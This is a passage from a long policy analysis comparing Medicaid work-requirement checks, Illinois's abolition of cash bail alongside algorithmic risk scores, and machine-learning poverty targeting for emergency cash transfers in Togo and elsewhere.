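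Better tools also have to be adopted, but thirty states plan to keep their existing vendors because they are short of time and wary of untested products. Sixteen of those states use a company whose earlier eligibility software made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

### Nebraska's first results

Nebraska applied the work requirement to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members from the July renewals. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said in Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday* that the state had some advantages because it owns its eligibility system and does not have to wait for a vendor. But even before the requirement took effect, more than half of the people the state removed from Medicaid had not completed the renewal process, according to *A Closer Look at Nebraska* by the health research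 group KFF.

By the end of September, the state had reported that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it because of the requirement. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) shows that 92 percent of the existing members who lost coverage and 84 percent of the refused applicants had not provided the information the state asked for. The true total may be much higher, because the state turned down another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason" and has not explained what that covers.

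A missing reply does not show whether a person was working. Some people probably did not reply because they knew they would fail the work requirement. But the state did not learn which ones, so it cannot tell how many of its refusals were correct. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a cancer patient who was told that he had lost his coverage.

In the same data, 61 percent of the people who kept coverage were exempt, mostly as parents or as medically frail. Another 2,449 met the requirement through work or a similar activity, 97 percent of them on the basis of income. The Georgetown centre takes this as evidence that wage records can be used for most of the checking. It may also mean that people who volunteer, study or work for cash struggled to prove it and dropped out.

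If those two groups include everyone who kept coverage, the state renewed about 6,300 people. Nebraska Appleseed, an advocacy group, counts 533 members who lost coverage through August in *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. That would be about 8 percent of those who came up for renewal, though the two counts may not cover the same months. Gonshorowski had estimated that about 200 people would lose coverage from 1 August, according to News From The States.

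Some people may not have applied at all. *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports that the state's association of health centres usually enrols about 15 people a month in Medicaid but enrolled none in May. This is weak evidence, since it covers one month at one organisation.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. That is 29 percent of the 18.5 million who may face the test, close to Arkansas's one in four and far above Nebraska's 8 percent. But Nebraska's figure covers only one round of renewals, and from 2027 each member will go through two a year. For now, Nebraska also lets people declare volunteering and some exemptions without documents. Other states' results may depend on how ready they are. In Arizona, the number of people on SNAP, which also has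 a work test, has halved since June 2025, and state officials blame their own difficulties in applying the new rules, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

### What a state can remove without repeal

No state can drop the test while the law stands, but states have several choices about how many judgments to make and how hard each one is. The choice with the most effect is the *look-back*, the period in which a person must have met the requirement. A state may require new applicants to have met it for one, two or three months immediately before applying. For existing members, it may accept any one month since the last renewal or require more, up to every month since then.

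Suppose a waitress earns over $580 in seven months out of ten, at random.

| Rule | Her chance of passing |
|---|---|
| The month before she applies | 70% |
| All three months before she applies | 34% |
| Any one of the six months since her last renewal | 99.9% |
| Every one of those six months | 12% |

In practice, bad months tend to cluster, which narrows the gaps but would not change the order. She works the same amount in every row. With perfect payroll data, she would have a 12 percent chance of passing under the strictest rule, while under the most lenient rule even poor data would usually show one good month. Nebraska uses the most lenient rule for renewals and a one-month requirement for applicants.

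A state can also ask CMS for a hardship exception that covers everyone in a county if unemployment there reaches 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. With national unemployment at 4 percent, as in 2024, the threshold is 6 percent. Nobody in the county has to apply, so one decision based on published statistics replaces thousands of decisions about individuals, though it also excuses some people who could easily have found work.

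A state can also exempt people automatically by treating every listed diagnosis as proof of frailty, so that it no longer judges how each person's illness affects her work. It will excuse some people who could hold a job, and it may have to defend the list to federal auditors. At least six states will instead require documents from people who are too sick to work, according to ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026).

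States have less discretion over renewals because Congress requires two a year for this group. A state cannot go back to one, but it can choose not to add checks in between. The exemption for some SNAP households lets a state rely on a decision another office has already made, but a family that loses its food aid also loses that exemption.

On 13 November CMS announced that until 30 June 2027 states may run the test without refusing or removing anyone for failing it. States have until 11 December to choose. About a dozen have said they will accept, while Iowa, whose requirement was due to start on 1 December, has declined. In a state that accepts, officials and software will still judge each person, but no one will lose insurance because of a mistake. The state could use this time to measure the error rate by phoning a random sample of the people it would have dropped and finding out how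 many were working or ill. CMS urges states to test their data matching and letters during these months, but its announcement does not mention such a check.

Only Congress can end the need to determine whether each person worked or had a good reason not to. A state could avoid the test by ending coverage for its adult group, but those people would then lose the insurance that the test puts at risk. Congress could also keep the requirement but reverse the burden of proof, so that people stayed covered unless the state had evidence that they were not complying. States would still have to judge compliance, but no one would lose coverage just for failing to respond.

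### When the test is the goal

Supporters of the requirement can reply that ending the checks would give up its aim, which is that adults who are able to work should do so in return for public insurance. Supporters of an income test for school meals can't make the same argument, because a school that stops checking incomes still feeds poor children. The June rule describes Medicaid for adults who are able to work as "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout". Gonshorowski told Tradeoffs in *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the policy was a chance to "reach out a hand" to members, and supporters expect it to lift people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years.

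The strength of the reply depends on which of these aims is meant. If the aim is to get more people into work, the Arkansas surveys are the best evidence, and they found no effect. Supporters can fairly say that the rule could not have motivated the third of people who had never heard of it, and that the programme ran for less than a year. CMS also cites research linking work with better health. But it acknowledges that healthy people also find it easier to work, so the research does not show that a work requirement makes anyone healthier.

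Any saving from work requirements depends on people losing coverage. Members of the adult group cost about $10,000 each a year, so saving $325 billion means removing about 32 million years of coverage, or about four million fewer people covered each year from 2027 to 2034. If under 5 percent of people failed to comply nationally, as in Arkansas, a perfectly accurate test would remove fewer than a million of the 18.5 million people and save at most about $74 billion. The share may well be higher in the wider age range that the national rule covers. Even so, much of the expected saving probably comes from people who meet the requirement but cannot prove it, and better software would reduce that saving.

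The strongest version of the reply is about fairness. Someone may believe that able adults owe something in return for public insurance, whatever the effect on employment or the budget, and no survey can refute that. A person with this view would keep the test, but would also have a reason to object when a state drops a cleaner who worked all month and missed a letter, because the cleaner did the work she owed.

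Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to reverse the changes to Medicaid. President Trump, who signed those changes into law in July 2025, could veto a repeal, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

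## Abolishing cash bail or scoring defendants for risk

In most American states, a defendant who cannot pay bail may stay in jail even if she is harmless and would show up for trial. Many courts now try to improve the decision about whom to jail before trial by giving judges a *risk score*, a statistical forecast of how a defendant will behave during that time. Illinois instead became the first state to abolish cash bail completely, in September 2023. For many charges, it also took away judges' power to order jail at the start of a case.

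### What a judge has to predict

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, release her with conditions such as supervision, set bail, or keep her in jail. The defendant is legally innocent, so the decision depends mostly on whether the judge thinks she will miss court or commit a crime if released.

Under cash bail, release also depends on money. In the old Illinois system, a defendant usually had to pay 10 percent of the amount the judge set. If bail was $5,000, a man who had threatened his neighbour went home the same day if he had $500, while a shoplifter without $500 stayed in jail. The payment is supposed to bring people back to court, but Ouss and Stevenson (2022) found no evidence that it does when they studied Philadelphia, where prosecutors stopped asking for bail in many lesser cases. Missed court dates and crime did not detectably rise, although the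 number of people in jail did not fall either.

The best-known risk score is the Public Safety Assessment. Its designers used 750,000 cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions to choose nine factors, including age, pending charges and past missed court dates, according to Laufer's (2019) undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice*. The tool rates the chance of a missed court date and the chance of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violence. The judge sees the result and may ignore it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found more than 60 percent of Americans live in places whose courts use such tools.

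### The New York simulation

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and colleagues argued in 2015 that some policy decisions need only a good forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, but not what causes rain. The researchers then tested the idea on bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had jailed about 26% of them. The researchers trained a model on age, charge and criminal record to predict who would miss court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider.

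Judges released about half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed court. They also jailed many people whom the model rated low risk.

Nobody can know whether the jailed defendants would have missed a hearing if released. Judges may also have jailed them for reasons that do not appear in the records, such as how they behaved in court. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts in New York assign cases to judges largely by shift, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

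Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Court records show what all 90 did next. Jailing the 10 the model rates riskiest would leave 80, as many as the strict judges released. The researchers could then count missed court dates in both groups without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, and they found fewer in the model's group.

The main estimates go further and assume that the model makes every decision. New York could then have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more missed dates. The second option would have meant jailing about 15 defendants in every 100 instead of 26, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities in jail. But the model would release some people whom every judge had jailed, so the estimates also assume that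 these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. The comparison between judges only partly supports the second assumption, since it starts with people whom at least the lenient judges were willing to release.

### Scores in real courtrooms

The New York model replaced the judge, but only on paper. In a courtroom, the judge reads the score and then decides.

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider defendants' risk scores and made release without bail the default for those with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. In a separate study of Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode the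 default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in about half of nearly 1,900 cases. The assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. In a later analysis of the same trial, decisions based on the score alone were generally less accurate than the judge's own.

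Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of judges in the bail system they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Results therefore depend on the quality of both the judge and the score, which makes it hard to apply findings from one court to another.

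New Jersey is the usual example of success with risk scores. Its jail population fell steeply after it introduced the Public Safety Assessment in 2017, but the same reform also nearly eliminated money bail and created detention hearings. Liu and colleagues point out that the effects of scores are often hard to separate from those of wider reforms. CUNY ISLG's *Ten Years of Advancing Safety and Justice* still concludes that scores, especially combined with more supervision, have probably reduced jail populations more than any other change in local practice, though it calls for more research.

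### Making the decision smaller

A risk score can mean the same thing for everyone and still produce more errors for one group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and in each, 60 percent of people rated high risk and 20 percent of people rated low risk will commit a new crime.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will commit a new crime | 400 | 250 |
| Rated high | 500 | 125 |
| Rated high but will not commit a crime | 200 | 50 |
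| Share of harmless people rated high | 33% | 7% |

A person in group A who would not commit a crime is five times as likely to get a high rating as one in group B. Computer scientists have proved that no score can both imply the same chance of crime in each group and equalise these error rates, unless the groups' crime rates are equal or the forecasts are perfect.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, responds to this in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) by arguing that reformers should reduce the scope and stakes of the decision instead of only choosing which errors to balance. For bail, that means jailing fewer people on the basis of a forecast and doing less harm to those with high scores. If a high score led to a text message instead of jail, the 200 false alarms in group A would matter much less. Green also argued in *Data Science as Political Action* (2018)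 that even a perfectly accurate and fair score can legitimise an unjust practice and hinder deeper reform.

The argument depends first on pretrial jail being seriously harmful, and there is good evidence that it is. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared similar defendants who came before strict and lenient judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly through more guilty pleas, and less likely to hold a formal job later.

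The case for abolishing cash bail also depends on whether more people can be released without too much extra crime or too many missed court dates. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests was too small to distinguish from chance. Results were worse in California, where counties issued emergency orders during the pandemic that cut bail for many lesser charges. Premkumar found that rearrests rose at first, mostly for non-violent felonies. In counties that kept an order for at least a year, the overall increase faded but the increase in felony rearrests persisted.

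Green's claim that risk scores hold back deeper reform is the hardest to support. New Jersey adopted a score and almost ended money bail in the same reform, and Illinois judges still use scores after the state abolished cash bail. Distrust of scores may have helped preserve cash bail in California. In 2020, voters there rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, after some civil rights groups joined the bail industry in opposing it.

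### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) criticises the wider class of systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. It raises seven objections for the organisations that build or use such systems to answer. The table applies each objection to bail scores and to a judge deciding without a score.

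| Objection | Bail scores | A judge without a score |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Applies: a score does not show whether jail, supervision or a reminder would help | Applies, but she can ask what would help |
| The outcome in the data is not the one that matters | Applies: the data record arrests, not crimes, and do not separate fleeing from missing a bus | Applies less, since she can ask why someone missed court |
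| The data come from another time or place | Applies, especially after a reform changes who goes home | She knows the area but rarely learns what happened to the people she jailed |
| Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately | Applies | Applies |
| Adjusting the algorithm cannot remove differences between groups | Applies, as the example of the two groups shows | Applies |
| A fair appeal uses up the time that automation saves | Weak: a hearing takes place anyway | Does not apply |
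| People change their behaviour to suit the system | Weak for defendants, who cannot change their age or past record | Applies to prosecutors, who choose the charge |

Most of these objections also apply to judges, so they do not show that a judge would decide better without the score. They better support making fewer such decisions, with or without a score.

The first objection has practical consequences. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth among New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences. A court can send everyone a reminder without predicting who will forget. The third objection is more serious if jail itself makes people riskier. Laufer found evidence in Philadelphia that incarceration raises the chance of later convictions, even after accounting for the usual risk factors. Someone who was jailed would then get a higher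 score next time partly because of the earlier decision to jail them. One thesis on one city cannot establish how large this effect is.

### What Illinois changed

The Illinois Pretrial Fairness Act makes release the default. A judge can order detention at the start of a case only if the prosecutor asks for it and the charge is on a list set by law. The list mainly covers violent or forcible felonies, felonies that carry a mandatory prison sentence, and domestic battery. An amendment added several of these, along with hate crimes and attempts at listed crimes, according to a briefing from Senator Robert Peters. Courts can also detain people who are likely to flee, but they rarely do. Retail theft and many drug offences are not on the list. Nearly half of the people arrested in Cook County, which includes Chicago, cannot legally be detained after their first court appearance, according to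 *Three things to know three years later* (Tabor and Kapoor, 2026), an article from Illinois Policy, a think tank that wants the list extended.

At the hearing the prosecutor has to establish three things by *clear and convincing evidence*, a stricter standard than in most civil cases and a looser one than for a criminal conviction:

1. The defendant probably committed an offence on the list.
2. She poses a real and present threat to someone or to the community, based on specific facts, or is likely to flee.
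3. No condition short of jail, such as supervision or a ban on contacting the victim, would deal with the danger.

The hearing normally takes place within two days of the first appearance. The prosecutor may summarise the evidence instead of calling witnesses, and the judge must give written reasons for detention, which the defendant can appeal. The defendant now has a lawyer. When judges set bail, only about a third of defendants in smaller rural counties had one, David Olson of Loyola University Chicago told officials, according to WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026).

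The state has therefore removed the forecast for many lesser charges, at least at the first hearing. For serious charges, it has kept the forecast and put the burden of proof on the prosecutor.

### Fewer people in jail, then more

Olson's team at Loyola has the best data on the law's effects, though its published figures mostly compare Illinois before and after, with no other state as a control. In the first year, average jail populations fell by 14 percent in Cook and other urban counties and by 25 percent in rural ones. Before the law, about 33 percent of all defendants, and 61 percent of those with charges that now allow detention, were still in jail three days after their arrest. The Daily Herald reports that these shares fell to 9 and 33 percent. Jail populations fell by less partly because most stays under cash bail had been brief, as Capitol News Illinois reported from Loyola's research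 before the law took effect.

Olson, Griffin and Stemen found in *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?* that the county's jail population fell 14 percent by January 2024, then rose 28 percent by June 2025, to about 10 percent above its level on the day before the law took effect. The number of cases in which the law allows detention had hardly changed. In the first year, prosecutors asked for detention in about 30 percent of these cases and judges agreed 60 percent of the time. By June 2025, the figures were 44 and 67 percent. The chance that a defendant in such a case would be jailed after a hearing therefore rose from about 18 to 29 percent, though the list of charges that allow detention had not changed.

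Prosecutors' requests for detention began to rise at the end of 2024, when Eileen O'Neill Burke took office as the county's chief prosecutor. She requires her staff to seek detention for certain gun charges, whatever the circumstances. The higher rates of requests and approvals account for 41 percent of the increase in jail admissions between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

Another 37 percent came from people who entered jail soon after their first appearance although their charge did not allow detention. Most had probably missed court or been charged again. A judge can jail someone for up to 30 days for missing a hearing and can revoke release after a new charge for a felony or a serious misdemeanour, even if neither charge is on the detention list. Judges who could not detain these people at the first hearing could therefore still do so at a later one, where the state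 has much less to prove. Jail admissions for retail theft doubled, from 709 to 1,437.

Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, found that jail numbers across the state were still below their old level in July 2025, but Cook and a few other large counties had exceeded theirs. The total number of people in jail or under supervision before trial had risen by 17 percent. Olson and colleagues attribute much of the growth in supervision to a new state office that began offering it in counties that had none. The reform may therefore have spared some people jail while subjecting others to check-ins they would not have had before.

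In the first year, the share of eligible cases in which prosecutors sought detention ranged from 15 percent in one county to 95 percent in another, according to Griffin (2024) in *Front & Center #7*, a Loyola newsletter. Olson said in April 2026 that each of the state's 102 counties carries out the policy in its own way.

### Missed court dates and new charges

Warrants for missed hearings did not rise in the first year, although critics had expected that people with no money at stake would not come back to court. In April 2026 Olson said that missed court dates had changed little. This fits what Ouss and Stevenson found in Philadelphia.

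The evidence on crime is weaker. Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reports that 94 percent of more than 177,000 people released in Cook County have faced no new charge for an offence against a person. The coalition campaigned for the law. Its figure leaves out new charges for theft, drugs and other offences. It also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the share would have been higher or lower with cash bail.

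Comparisons of outcomes before and after the law disagree. In the law's first seven months, 11 percent of released defendants in Cook County faced new charges, against 18.2 percent in 2021, according to the Daily Herald's *How's cashless bail going?*. But many of those released under the law had been free for only a few weeks. Illinois Policy's *SAFE-T Act Year 1* found that court attendance rose in the first year and that the rate of new crimes on release fell. Two years later, Tabor and Kapoor reported that among similar defendants, more went free after the change and more faced new charges while free. They also note that the fall in overall crime matches the national trend, and Griffin had cautioned after the first year that crime might have fallen further without the law.

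Some of this disagreement may arise because one side counts people and the other compares rates. Cook County had already cut back its use of cash bail in 2017. MacArthur Foundation's *Cook County bail reform had no effect on new criminal activity* reports Loyola's finding that 17 percent of released defendants had a new case both before and after that earlier reform. Missed court dates rose from 17 to 20 percent. Suppose a reform raises the number released from 700 to 800 in every 1,000 defendants and the rate of new cases stays at 17 percent. The number of people with new cases rises from 119 to 136. Supporters can truthfully report that the rate did not change, and opponents can truthfully report that 17 more people faced new charges. Whether that increase is worth having 100 fewer people in jail is a value judgment.

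The law requires two state bodies to collect and publish figures on jail, rearrest and court attendance. They have not done so, and the MacArthur Justice Center has sued to make them.

### A hearing instead of a price

For defendants who still face detention, the stakes may be higher than under cash bail. A family could sometimes borrow enough to pay bail, even when the amount was large. A defendant under a detention order cannot pay to be released and stays in jail until the trial or until a judge changes the order.

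Over two months in spring 2025, volunteers from a network that supports the law watched 167 detention hearings at Chicago's main criminal court. Judges ordered detention in 73.8 percent of them. The prosecutors' figures are lower, at about two-thirds for those two months and 64 percent for all of 2025, according to Miller (2026) in *Isabel's afternoon roundup*. In *Changing Landscapes* (Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, 2026), one volunteer wrote that the burden of proof seemed to be on the defence.

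Judges also had risk scores. WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of the defendants had low scores, and that judges jailed 80 percent of these or put them on electronic monitoring, about 41 people out of 51. This does not show that the judges were wrong, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and a judge may know about a threat that the score leaves out. The chief judge's office said that judging the law by its detention rate is misleading because there is no quota. But two-thirds of the hearings concerned gun possession, and nearly a third of gun possession cases end in dismissal or acquittal.

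A more accurate score could help in these hearings, where the state still has to predict who is dangerous. The New York estimates suggest that the gain could be large, but only if judges followed the score. Even then, a score would help with only part of the second point the prosecutor has to prove. It does not show whether the defendant committed the offence or whether supervision would be enough.

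Griffin reports that hearings have become more deliberate where detention is possible, and that judges no longer have to set a bail amount in hundreds of minor cases. According to the Coalition to End Money Bond, courts used to collect more than $140 million a year in bail payments, which families now keep. The state lost less revenue than that, because courts would have returned some of the money to defendants at the end of their cases.

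### Pressure from Washington

On 25 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against cashless bail. It directed the attorney general to list states and cities that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and directed federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. *Front & Center Newsletter #11* (Griffin, 2025) describes how the order brought national attention to Loyola's research. The president cannot repeal a state's bail law, and Illinois still had no cash bail in September 2026, three years after abolishing it. But the threat to Illinois's federal funding is still a reason for other states to hesitate. The order can't have caused the Cook County jail to fill up again, because the jail's population had passed its old level before Trump signed it.

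## Emergency cash in Togo and the case for targeting

Free school meals and the Dutch childcare plan both cost more once nobody checks incomes, and their supporters expect taxpayers to cover the difference. When a government cannot raise more money, every payment to someone who could manage without it leaves less for someone who could not. Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, was in that position when Covid-19 arrived in March 2020. More than half of its people live below the international poverty line, and the lockdown stopped many from working.

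### How Novissi chose whom to pay

On 8 April 2020 Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi, which means solidarity in the Ewé language. The government had no list of poor people. The last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth, but a voter register from late 2019 recorded people's home areas and occupations. Novissi therefore began with informal workers, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, around the capital, Lomé. They applied by dialling a code on any mobile phone and entering a few details. Those who qualified received $20 to $22.50 a month through mobile money, a service that lets people hold and send cash by phone. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

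The charity GiveDirectly then funded $4 million of payments in rural areas. The government wanted the money to go to the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) show in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* that the informal-work rule would have missed 78 percent of the poorest people there, while drawing names at random would have missed 70 percent.

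The researchers ranked the cantons using wealth estimates from satellite images, and then ranked the people in them. Togo's statistics office phoned 8,915 mobile subscribers in September 2020 and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's daily consumption. They matched these estimates to phone records, condensed into roughly a thousand measures of calls, contacts, movements and spending, and trained a machine-learning model to find which patterns went with poverty. The model relied heavily on where people made their calls, and also on night-time calls, mobile data and mobile money. It then scored every subscriber in the country, and Novissi paid the registrants with the lowest estimated consumption.

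### How often the ranking was wrong

The money was enough for 29 percent of registrants, so the researchers calculated how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss. They also simulated a national programme using an earlier survey that measured consumption directly.

| Who gets the money | Poorest people missed, 100 poorest cantons | Poorest people missed, nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| People drawn at random | 70% | 71% |
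| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| People the phone model ranks poorest | 53% | 50% |
| People a proxy means test ranks poorest | No data | 37% |

A *proxy means test* estimates consumption from things an official can check, such as possessions and housing materials. It needs information about every household, and Togo had no register containing it. The 37 percent figure is also a best case, because these formulas lose accuracy as they age.

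Aiken and colleagues summarise these results as 4 to 21 percent fewer exclusion errors than geographic targeting, and 9 to 35 percent more than targeting with a full register. These are relative changes, so the 21 percent is the fall from 67 to 53 percent. GiveDirectly estimates that 4,000 to 8,000 more people received aid. Since the budget was fixed, these must be poor people who received aid instead of better-off ones.

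The model still missed more than half of the poorest. But 76 percent of the people in the phone survey lived on less than $1.90 a day, so most of the money that didn't reach the poorest probably still went to poor people. With a model and phone records about 18 months out of date, the share of payments that reached the poorest fell by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic targeting.

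*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial of the rural programme, found that the payments improved recipients' food security and mental health and made them feel better off. The researchers measured these gains with surveys, and did not find similar ones when they used phone data. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, reports that later work in four countries found phone records reveal lasting wealth better than changing conditions such as hunger. In an emergency, a model based on phone records may find people who were already poor and overlook a taxi driver who lost his income last month.

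### Who never reached the ranking

People without a phone or SIM card could not receive the money. In the 2018–19 survey, 71 percent of rural men owned a phone, but only 33 percent of rural women did. Ownership had probably risen by late 2020, and people could register on a borrowed phone, but each needed their own SIM card and voter ID. The model could score only SIM cards used for a call or text between March and September. Of the SIM cards registered, 27 percent had no such record, perhaps because some applicants had bought new ones to apply.

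The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they checked only households with a working phone number, so they could not detect the much larger gap in phone ownership.

About 40 percent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72 percent of them succeeded, after four attempts on average. Among the poorest people who registered, the model correctly chose 61 percent. If these rates apply to 100 of the poorest voters, 40 tried to register, 29 succeeded and about 18 received money. A perfect model would have paid all 29. Paying every registrant without a model would also have reached all 29, but with about $26 each instead of $89. Either way, 71 would have received nothing. The estimate is rough because the poorest may have registered at a lower rate than others and the calculation ignores the SIM cards without a score.

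Ranking people by phone records also intrudes on their privacy. When someone in Togo sends mobile money, the operator records both phone numbers, the amount and both people's balances, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024). The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and asked survey respondents for consent, but the model scored millions of subscribers who had never applied for the rural payments. Paying everyone would not require any of these data.

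### Thirty each or a hundred for some

Suppose a region has a million people, 300,000 of them poor, and a relief budget of 30 million. It can pay everyone 30, or choose 300,000 people and pay them 100 each.

| Who gets paid | Payment | Total reaching the poor | Poor people who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 9 million | 0 |
| 300,000 people, 60% of them poor | 100 | 18 million | 120,000 |
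| 300,000 people, 47% of them poor, as with the phone model | 100 | 14.1 million | 159,000 |
| 300,000 people drawn at random | 100 | 9 million | 210,000 |

The poor's share of the money equals their share of the population under a universal payment and their share of the recipients under targeting. Targeting therefore sends the poor more money in total if it selects them more often than a random draw would. The increase depends on what share of the population is poor. Perfect targeting would more than triple the poor's money if they were 30 percent of the population, but would raise it by only a quarter if they were 80 percent.

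Targeting is usually the better choice for someone who wants to do the most good with the money. If only benefits to the poor count, targeting at 60 percent accuracy does more good when a poor person gains more than five-thirds as much from 100 as from 30. That is likely, unless 30 buys enough food to get through the crisis and the other 70 goes on less urgent things. For someone who wants fewer people below the poverty line, the choice depends on how far below it poor people are. If they are 80 short, targeting lifts 180,000 over the line and the universal payment lifts nobody. If they are 20 short, the universal payment lifts all 300,000.

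Someone who cares most about the worst off would pay everyone, because targeting leaves 120,000 poor people with nothing. So would someone who thinks equally poor people should be treated equally. Supporters of targeting can reply that a poor person who did not know how she would be ranked would have a 60 percent chance of getting 100, which is worth 60 on average, twice the 30 she would get if everyone were paid. Many people would accept that gamble. But the model's mistakes aren't random, and a poor woman whose phone use resembles a richer person's will be excluded every time the government uses the same model, so the reply is more convincing for a single emergency payment than for a permanent benefit.

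### The same comparison in Indonesia and Peru

Hanna and Olken (2018) compared the two approaches in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, using household surveys from Indonesia and Peru, which both have cash programmes for roughly the poorest third of the population. They fitted a proxy means test to half of each survey and used it to choose recipients in the other half. They kept the budget fixed, at about $1.83 billion a year in Indonesia and $274 million in Peru, and moved the cut-off from paying almost nobody to paying everyone. They compared the results using a formula that values extra money far more for poor households than for rich ones.

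The best programmes paid only 19 percent of Indonesians and 18 percent of Peruvians, and did much better than paying everyone. They also missed 58 and 52 percent of the people they were meant for. Much of this was deliberate, because the formula favoured larger payments to fewer people. In Indonesia, the target group made up 33 percent of the population, so a programme that paid 19 percent would have missed at least 42 percent of the group even with a perfect test. Hanna and Olken tried two other weightings and reached similar conclusions, and Aiken and colleagues found the same for Togo, provided that the government chose the number and size of payments well.

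Scrapping the test would have saved little money, because running it cost only 0.8 percent of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Peru. But these simulations leave out what applicants have to do, which caused much of the harm in the American programmes. They also assume that everyone who qualifies gets paid and that nobody's income changes after the survey. Real targeted programmes would therefore do worse than the simulated ones, and a universal programme might too, since many poor countries have no complete list of residents and no easy way to pay them all.

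### How good the predictions are

In 2023 GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) used the programme to compare ways of finding the poorest 21 percent, checking each against detailed spending surveys of about 5,000 households. A proxy means test found 52 percent of them and a phone model found 32 percent. Meetings at which neighbours ranked one another's households found 26 percent, and choosing by area found 24 percent, while a random draw would have found 21 percent.

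On a fixed budget, the proxy means test would thus send the poorest about two and a half times as much as a universal payment would, and the phone model about one and a half times as much. But the same study cites a 2004 review in which a quarter of poverty-targeted programmes in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. Replacing one of those programmes with equal payments would help the poor on the same budget.

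Accuracy also costs money. In the Ethiopian example from *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), surveying a household costs about $13 and a transfer is $100, so eight surveys cost about as much as one transfer. Aiken and colleagues find that the cheaper phone model does more good when the budget is small compared with the number of households to screen, which they estimate is true of up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. In a 2025 pilot in Malawi, digital targeting also cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half and operating costs by 40 percent, according to J-PAL. Using more sophisticated models to predict poverty often improves targeting only modestly, according to research reviewed in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025).

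### Being ranked in Jordan

Jordan's cash programme, Takaful, launched in 2019 with World Bank financing, uses such a test. Applicants report their income, expenses and meter numbers, and the National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, adds data from 37 government agencies. An algorithm ranks households that meet the basic rules on 57 indicators, and the fund pays the ones ranked poorest. In 2022 it paid 120,000 households 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

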